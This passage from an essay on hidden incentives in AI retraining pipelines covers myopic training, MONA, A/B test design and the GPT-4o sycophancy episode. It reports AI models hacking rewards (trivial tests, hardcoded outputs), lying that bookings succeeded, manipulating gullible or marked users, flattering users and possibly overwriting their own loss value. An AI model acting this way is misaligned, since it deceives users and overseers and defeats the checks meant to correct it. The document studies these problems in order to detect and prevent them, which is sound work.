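| Pooled | 1,000 | −0.18 | 1,000 | −0.32 |

Within each version, defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating. Cooperating still looks better by 0.14 in the pooled log, because most of the cooperative moves came from the version whose past behaviour had created good conditions.

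A company's logs can have the same structure. Suppose version 1 of an assistant usually admits when it is unsure, while version 2 usually bluffs. Users rate a confident bluff more highly than an admission, but users of an assistant that often bluffs grow wary and rate everything it does lower. With the numbers in the table, either log alone favours bluffing, but the pooled log favours admitting uncertainty. For a new model that bluffs half the time and admits uncertainty the other half, the policy gradient on the pooled log, without importance weights or a baseline, is +0.035 with respect to the log-odds of admitting uncertainty, while the gradient of the immediate rating is −0.125.

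Here the mistake favours honesty, but only because of how the example is set up. If users had rated everything higher in version 1's month because of a public holiday, the log would look the same, and the update would attribute the holiday's effect to admitting uncertainty. Nothing in the pooled log distinguishes these explanations.

Importance weights remove the error, giving average rewards of −0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, which is the correct gap. Subtracting each version's own average reward instead gives a gap with the right sign but the wrong size. Both corrections also remove the accidental credit for influence, so the update again rewards only the immediate rating.

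### Why an ordinary gradient does not favour manipulation

Plain training passed both of Krueger and colleagues' tests. Abram Demski argues in his essay *Partial Agency* (2019) that we should expect this of supervised learning in general, though he describes the essay as very rough intuitions.

Suppose a neural network could make question 2 much easier by answering question 1 slightly worse. The gradient on question 2 strengthens the parts of the network that produced the good answer, but not specifically the parts that made the question easy. The gradient on question 1 weakens those parts because they made that answer worse. In policy-gradient terms, the update has no influence term.

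Demski allows one exception. By chance, the same parts of the network might both manipulate question 2 and exploit the result, and the gradient on question 2 would then reinforce the manipulation. He considers this fragile, because other parts that can also give the easy answer will share the reward without losing any reinforcement for the manipulation. Suppose the easy answer earns 1 unit of reinforcement and the manipulation loses 0.3. A part that does both alone gains 0.7. If three other parts can also give the easy answer, each of the four receives 0.25, and the manipulating part has a net loss of 0.05 every time.

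The exception matters more when manipulation doesn't worsen the model's score, as on the video platform whose predictions raised watch time. There, the prediction that lengthens viewing is itself scored against the longer viewing time, so no part of the model has to take a loss to create an effect that another part exploits. The simulated news site shifted its audience under plain training for much the same reason.

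One commenter attributed the result to the assumption that training examples are independent. Demski replied that his argument does not depend on that assumption, and gave Solomonoff induction as a counterexample. This idealised prediction method weighs all computable hypotheses and does not assume independent examples. A hypothesis that loses some accuracy by manipulating the data ends up with less weight than one that only predicts the resulting easier data.

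By the same reasoning, selection between models favours manipulation when a model that sacrifices present performance for future performance does not share the benefit with its competitors. Another commenter on the essay suggested that evolutionary algorithms would tend to produce models that make this sacrifice, but later withdrew the argument. Population-based training did produce such learners, but each had its own environment, so competitors could not share the benefit. With context swapping, competitors could share it, and the sacrifice no longer gave a learner an advantage. Candidate models that share one user population are partly in the same position as learners under context swapping, because each gains from the goodwill that the others create.

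### Boundaries and learned goals

Demski thinks nearly all learning is episodic, because a learner has to face similar situations repeatedly and get feedback each time. Training code may reset the environment after each episode, or it may discount later rewards until they hardly count, which he calls a soft boundary. Either way, the learner gets little or no credit for what happens beyond the boundary, and his argument about reinforcement learning depends on this.

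In a deployed system, the boundary between episodes exists only in the training code. A user who returns the next day begins a new episode in the log but remembers the last one. A commenter objected that a soft boundary does not rule out a model with longer-term aims, because a model whose objective discounts the future gradually, or one that hides its aims, could behave during training much like a model that optimizes only for the current episode. The commenter added that for many training setups the longer-term aim may be simpler to learn.

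This objection concerns what a model has learned, while the gradient argument concerns what training reinforces. Demski agrees that the two can differ. If a network develops an internal process that plans towards a goal, that process may receive credit from many examples and have few competing parts to share it with. In a reply to the essay, Wei Dai imagined a question-answering model that learns to minimise the loss value stored in the computer's memory. It would give good answers as long as that was the best way to lower the number, and might overwrite the number once it could. Another commenter thought such a goal unlikely, because a model would have to understand a lot about the computer it runs on to represent that goal, and expected training to find simpler ones. More generally, a capable model might reason about its own training and choose outputs partly for how they will change the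 model, whatever credit the update assigns.

The exchange contains no experiments, and none of Krueger and colleagues' learners could plan. So although their results support Demski's claim about what gradients reinforce, they don't show which goals a large language model would acquire under a one-answer window.

### Approval in place of later rewards

AI safety researchers call training with a very short credit window *myopic*. A purely myopic reward is of little use for tasks whose value only shows later, so some have proposed having a supervisor judge at each step whether the action is a good idea in the long run. Richard Ngo argued against relying on this in 2020, because the supervisor has to imagine the outcome, and an outcome that would fool them in reality can also fool them in imagination. In his example, an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time, and the finished book would contain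 propaganda in favour of AI. The supervisor imagines that book, likes it, and rewards the opening paragraph that leads to it.

In the spreadsheet example, a supervisor can completely restore the effect of the long window. If the supervisor foresees how each answer affects the next question and scores the answer by the total acceptance it will lead to, the one-answer update is −0.042, the same as with a two-answer window. A model that predicts from a single answer whether a user will return next month would have the same effect if the company used its prediction as an immediate reward. The window in the training code would still be one answer.

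Lindner co-authored a 2025 paper on MONA (*myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*). MONA trains each step separately on the sum of a reward for its immediate result and a reward for whether a supervisor thinks the step is a good idea. Later rewards don't count towards earlier steps. This is meant to prevent a model from learning to set up a reward several steps ahead by means the supervisor doesn't understand.

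In one of the paper's experiments, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model rated the tests for correctness, and the code earned a reward for passing the model's own tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning over both steps, the model learned to write trivial tests. For example, it checked only that an empty list gives zero, then wrote code that always returned zero. With MONA, the model did not learn to do this, and its code solved more of the real problems even though its measured reward was lower.

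Filan asked why MONA prevents trivial tests, since a trivial test can still be correct. Lindner explained that the rater, though told to judge correctness, probably also preferred more thorough tests. He and his colleagues had not run the experiment with a rater that judged correctness alone. If he is right, MONA helps by removing the reward for writing easy tests, but the rater's mild preference for good tests probably also contributes. MONA doesn't address cheating within a single step. Some models wrote code that listed the expected output for each test input, and a penalty on long programs discouraged this.

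Discussing Ngo's argument, Lindner conceded that the best possible policy under MONA could still manipulate the supervisor. But he said training is much less likely to find such a policy, because the early steps of a hidden plan usually look odd to a supervisor and so earn less approval than ordinary steps. Filan answered that a harmful step might look promising, for example if the supervisor correctly predicts a high reward but not how it will come about.

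Filan and Lindner agreed that the danger comes from a supervisor who foresees an outcome but not its cause. In the spreadsheet example, a supervisor who doesn't foresee the effect on later questions scores A 0.4 and B 0.8, so training favours B. A supervisor who foresees that people will accept more answers after A, and that this is because A keeps them on easy questions, can refuse to count those acceptances. But one who foresees the extra acceptances without the reason for them would reward A, the worse answer to the spreadsheet question. Filan thought a prediction market on outcomes could have the same problem, because its participants might correctly bet on a good result that depends on something bad. Lindner expected this partial foresight to be rarer than either ignorance or full understanding.

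How much capability MONA gives up is unknown. Lindner places MONA's capability between that of training on final outcomes and that of imitating people. He expects MONA to exceed human level in some areas, because people can often recognise a good idea that they would not have had. He does not expect it to match what outcome training could achieve with a well-specified reward. Filan suggested training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval signal, to see how far it could surpass the amateur, but DeepMind had not done this.

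MONA also affects only how credit moves between steps during training. If a company trained ten models with MONA and launched the one whose users came back most often, it would still be selecting a model for its long-term effects on users.

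## Checking a retraining pipeline

The credit window in the training code covers only one of the places where a pipeline can reward an output for its later effects. An engineer who wants to know what a whole pipeline rewards can go through it in this order:

1. For each logged example, write down the number that multiplies its score term, and list every later event that the number depends on.
2. List every point at which a person or a program chooses between checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and the metric behind each choice.
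3. Find out which outputs the pipeline drops before training.
4. Run the pipeline in a simulator where changing later inputs pays off, and see whether the trained model does it.
5. Assign model versions to live users at random, keep one group on an unchanged model, and compare what the groups send in the next round.

The first three take a few days of reading code and asking colleagues. The last two produce measurements.

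### The multiplier of each example

In accepted-only fine-tuning, the multiplier of a logged answer is 1 or 0, depending on one later event, the click. Other events can affect the multiplier without appearing in the training code. Suppose 10% of users who receive answer B to the spreadsheet question close their accounts within a month, against 2% of those who receive A, and the company deletes the records of people who leave. A training job run at the end of the month uses 216 accepted Bs and 274 accepted As, so B's share is 0.44 instead of 0.46. The multiplier now also depends on whether the user stayed, although nobody chose to reward that.

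The table gives the multiplier for each kind of pipeline. The last three columns list what the pipeline takes into account when it favours one output over another: the sampled output, its effect on later inputs, and its effect on later weights.

| Pipeline | Multiplier | Sampled output | Later inputs | Later weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All logs, cross-entropy | 1 | Copies it, however users react | No | No |
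| Accepted answers only | 1 or 0 | Yes, mixed with how often the old model gave it | Only if the filter uses later events | No |
| Per-interaction policy gradient | r − b | Yes | No | No |
| Importance-weighted policy gradient | w(r − b) | Yes, corrected for how often the old model gave it | No | No |
| Session reward | Session total − b | Yes | Until the session ends | Practically no |
| Selection by A/B test | None, because the test ranks whole models | Only through the model's average | Until the trial ends | Only if each candidate retrains on its own users' logs during the trial |

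Measuring the reward over a very long period doesn't change the last column much. If the reward were for returning within a month and a new model were deployed every five hours, the reward would span more than 100 versions. But an answer changes the weights for all users, and its multiplier counts the effect of that change on only one of them.

### Choices between checkpoints and dropped outputs

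A launch decision is a choice between checkpoints, and so is stopping training when a score peaks or keeping a learning rate because last month's model did well with it. For each choice, the engineer can ask whether the metric would rise if the same model served easier users. A score on a fixed test set doesn't depend on who the users are. The share of edits that stay in the code, which Cursor used in its A/B test of Composer, could rise because the model had changed its users or their requests, so choosing by that metric can reward a model for changing them.

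The engineer can find dropped outputs by counting the records of each output type at every stage between the server and the training job. Composer's broken tool calls, which the pipeline discarded, would have shown up as many records at the first stage and none at the last. The same count is useful for timeouts, refusals and overlong conversations. It is also useful for users who opt out of training, because the model still affects them but isn't trained on their reactions.

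### A planted incentive

The simulator needs an output that lowers immediate reward but makes later inputs easier. Krueger and colleagues' tests include such an output, as does the spreadsheet example, where users who receive A go on to ask easier questions. The engineer runs the whole pipeline, including any selection between models, once with the output's effect on later inputs switched on and once with it switched off. If the final models differ by more than random seeds explain, the pipeline gives outputs credit for their influence on later inputs. In the spreadsheet example, switching the effect on leaves the first gradient unchanged with a one-answer window and reverses its sign with a two-answer window.

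Giving some simulated users an arbitrary marker makes the test more sensitive. In one variation of the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot could identify the simulated users who rewarded harmful encouragement only by their favourite colour. It learned to encourage users who liked red and behaved properly with those who liked blue, and it learned this faster than when the notes described the exploitable users as gullible. In the spreadsheet simulator, the engineer could link A to easier questions only for users with the marker, then compare the trained model's answers to pairs of users who differ only in the marker.

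A model that ignores the incentive proves little unless training in the same simulator can produce a model that finds it. The engineer should therefore include a run with a deliberately long window. But when Williams and colleagues trained over as many as 10 steps of conversation, harmful behaviour didn't increase much compared with one or two steps. They attributed this to unstable training and expected better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective.

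### Randomising by user

A live test has to assign each user to one model version for the whole test. If the server picks a version at random for each request, every user's history mixes both versions, and a change in what users ask next can't be clearly attributed to either one. The group on the unchanged model shows what people would have asked anyway, for example during exam season.

Google's search-advertising team faced a similar problem when it studied whether people learn to ignore ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, write that much of their method applies beyond advertising. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes the simplest design, with three random groups and two periods. One group uses the old version in both periods, another uses the new version in both, and the third switches from old to new after the first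 period. In the second period, the last two groups use the same version and differ only in what they used before, so a difference between them measures how the first period changed the users.

Suppose the old spreadsheet model gives B with probability 0.30 and the new one with probability 0.46. In the second period, users who have just switched accept 72% of answers to their follow-up questions, and those who had the new model all along accept 62%. With about 190 users per group, that 10-point gap is twice its standard error. An ordinary comparison of acceptance rates for the spreadsheet question would need fewer than 500 users per group, and the new model would have the higher rate.

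*Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* lists survivorship bias, selection bias and unstable cookies (the browser files that sites use to recognise returning visitors) as problems with long tests. A company can reduce survivorship bias by including everyone it originally assigned to the test in the comparison and counting people who left as sending no questions. It must also interpret question counts carefully, because worse search results make people search more at first and leave later.

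The best direct measurement of how a generative model's version changes users' inputs comes from an experiment with image generators. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024), 1,893 people had up to 25 minutes to reproduce a picture in at least ten attempts, with a bonus for the closest matches. Each person was randomly assigned to DALL‑E 2, its successor DALL‑E 3, or DALL‑E 3 with another model rewriting the prompts. People using DALL‑E 3 directly wrote prompts 24% longer than those using DALL‑E 2, and the gap widened over the attempts.

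Jahani and colleagues then ran the logged prompts through both models. Images from DALL‑E 3 users were closer to the target than images from users of the old model, by 0.0164 on a similarity scale. Running the old prompts on the new model gave a gain of 0.0084, and the changed prompts accounted for the other 0.0079. The new prompts gave no significant gain on the old model. A chatbot company can replay its logs the same way to see how much of an improvement comes from the model and how much from changes in what users ask. The participants were competing for a bonus and got immediate feedback, so they probably adapted faster than ordinary users would, and the size of the effect may not carry over.

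### Measuring the weight channel

Randomising users doesn't isolate the weight channel if both versions train on the same pooled log. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, models each new version as a function of the previous one and the pooled data. In Si's example, a video platform tests a ranking formula that favours long videos. The test group watches more long videos, and the shared prediction model trains on that data, which changes the control group's recommendations too. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, add that a new model in a small test learns from data that the existing model has shaped, so its measured effect can differ substantially from its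 effect after full launch.

One remedy is to train each version only on its own users' logs, but this leaves each with less data. Si instead keeps all the data and trains a classifier to predict which group a record came from. Each record's weight is the predicted probability that it came from the group whose model is being trained, divided by that group's share of users. This is an importance weight relative to the pooled log. For example, if two groups are the same size and their models give B 30% and 46% of the time, a logged B gets a weight of 1.21 when training the second model. Si tested the method only in simulations.

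With separate logs, a company can measure both channels in one experiment. It trains one successor on each group's log and serves each successor to a random half of each group. Suppose accepted-only fine-tuning produces successors that give B 46% and 63% of the time, and that in round two each user asks a follow-up question and then the spreadsheet question again. The average number of accepted answers per user is:

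| | Successor trained on the old version's log | Successor trained on the new version's log |
|---|---|---|
| Users who had the old version | 1.30 | 1.37 |
| Users who had the new version | 1.21 | 1.28 |

Moving across a row changes only the weights and adds about 0.07, while moving down a column changes only the users' history and subtracts about 0.10. Because these effects almost cancel, a company that kept each group on its own line of models would compare 1.30 with 1.28 and conclude that the versions were nearly equivalent.

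The closest published live test is in *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026), which studied software that bids for ad space and gets a log entry only when its bid wins. For two days, a reference model served all the traffic of one advertiser on one exchange and trained only on its own logs. For another two days, the reference model and an older model, both frozen, each served half the traffic to create a mixed log. Then five frozen versions each served 20% of the traffic for three days. Users clicked on 1.19% of the reference model's ads, 3.13% of the ads from a version trained on the whole mixed log, and 2.58% of the ads from a version trained without the older model's records.

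Oh and colleagues count the higher click rates as errors because the goal was to match the reference. Two versions that kept only records on which the models roughly agreed came closer to it, at 1.97% and 0.79%. However, the 95% intervals for the reference (0.71% to 1.78%) and the pooled version (1.48% to 5.25%) overlap, and the version without the older model's records was also far from the reference. The amount of data or chance may therefore explain much of the gap.

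The paper's simulation, run with ten random seeds, gave a clearer result. The distance from the reference policy was 6.61 with pooled logs, 0.80 with separate logs, and 0.51 when training also used the 22% of the other model's records on which both models would have chosen the same ad.

### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

The GPT‑4o update that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, staff had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted and had changed its system prompt. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

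In OpenAI's reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, and the multiplier is a weighted mix of reward signals that rate each response. The company believes that adding users' clicks, together with its other changes, weakened the primary signal, which had limited sycophancy. It doesn't explain how it turns clicks on old responses into ratings for new ones, but it mentions no later behaviour that would be part of the multiplier.

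User approval influenced both the training and the launch decision, which might have caught the training's mistake. OpenAI tested many of the changes separately, then combined them and gave the result to a small number of users in an A/B test that measured clicks, preferences between paired answers and usage patterns. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users in the trial liked it. Usage patterns might also have rewarded influence on later inputs, though OpenAI doesn't say how long the trial lasted or how much weight that metric had.

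The episode doesn't demonstrate either channel, since a model can learn flattery that users reward even when the training window covers only one answer. The closest evidence for the input channel involves the memory feature, which carries information from earlier conversations into later ones. OpenAI found that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. The weight channel would require flattering answers from this version to become training data for the next, and OpenAI's account doesn't describe that happening.

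One of OpenAI's promised remedies is to block launches over qualitative objections even when A/B tests look good, which adds a check that doesn't depend on user ratings. Another is to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but this would put users' later behaviour into the multiplier and so credit outputs through the input channel.

### Training on simulated user feedback

The experiments by Williams and colleagues allow a fuller check because the code is public. The researchers started from Meta's Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct and prepared about 128,000 opening situations in four families: therapy-style talks, bookings, advice on risky actions and political questions. In each iteration, another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training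 used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which raises the probability of thumbs-up outputs and lowers that of thumbs-down outputs. The multiplier is therefore positive for the thumbs-up conversations, negative for the thumbs-down conversations and zero for the remaining 14 out of 16.

The booking and advice conversations lasted two turns, and the average rating over both turns decided the label. The multiplier of the first message therefore depended on how the user felt after the second, so the input channel operated within a conversation. The therapy and political conversations had one turn, so the chatbot learned to encourage drug use or agree with extreme opinions from immediate ratings alone. The experiment was designed without an input channel between rounds. Every iteration drew on the prepared situations, so no user left, returned or asked something different because of an earlier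 answer.

Each iteration's conversations trained the next model, so the weight channel operated, but no multiplier depended on how well that next model performed. Harmful behaviour grew because the simulated users rewarded it again in each round. An earlier version of the experiment, which fine-tuned only on the best-rated conversations, gave similar results but converged more slowly and less reliably.

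In the booking conversations, the tool always failed and users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues had a second language model remove harmful conversations before training, the lying stopped, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather. The filter caught this less often. Adding the removed conversations to the thumbs-down set did not clearly improve results overall.

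Choosing checkpoints by public benchmarks would not have exposed the problem, because the trained models often scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety data, even at 75% of the training set, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. The harmful answers appeared mainly with the users who rewarded them, so a test has to include such users.

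The same pattern appeared with Google's Gemma‑2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. As evidence from people, Williams and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right. The GPT‑4o update followed about six months later and involved clicks from real users, but OpenAI published no figures for comparing the size of the effect.
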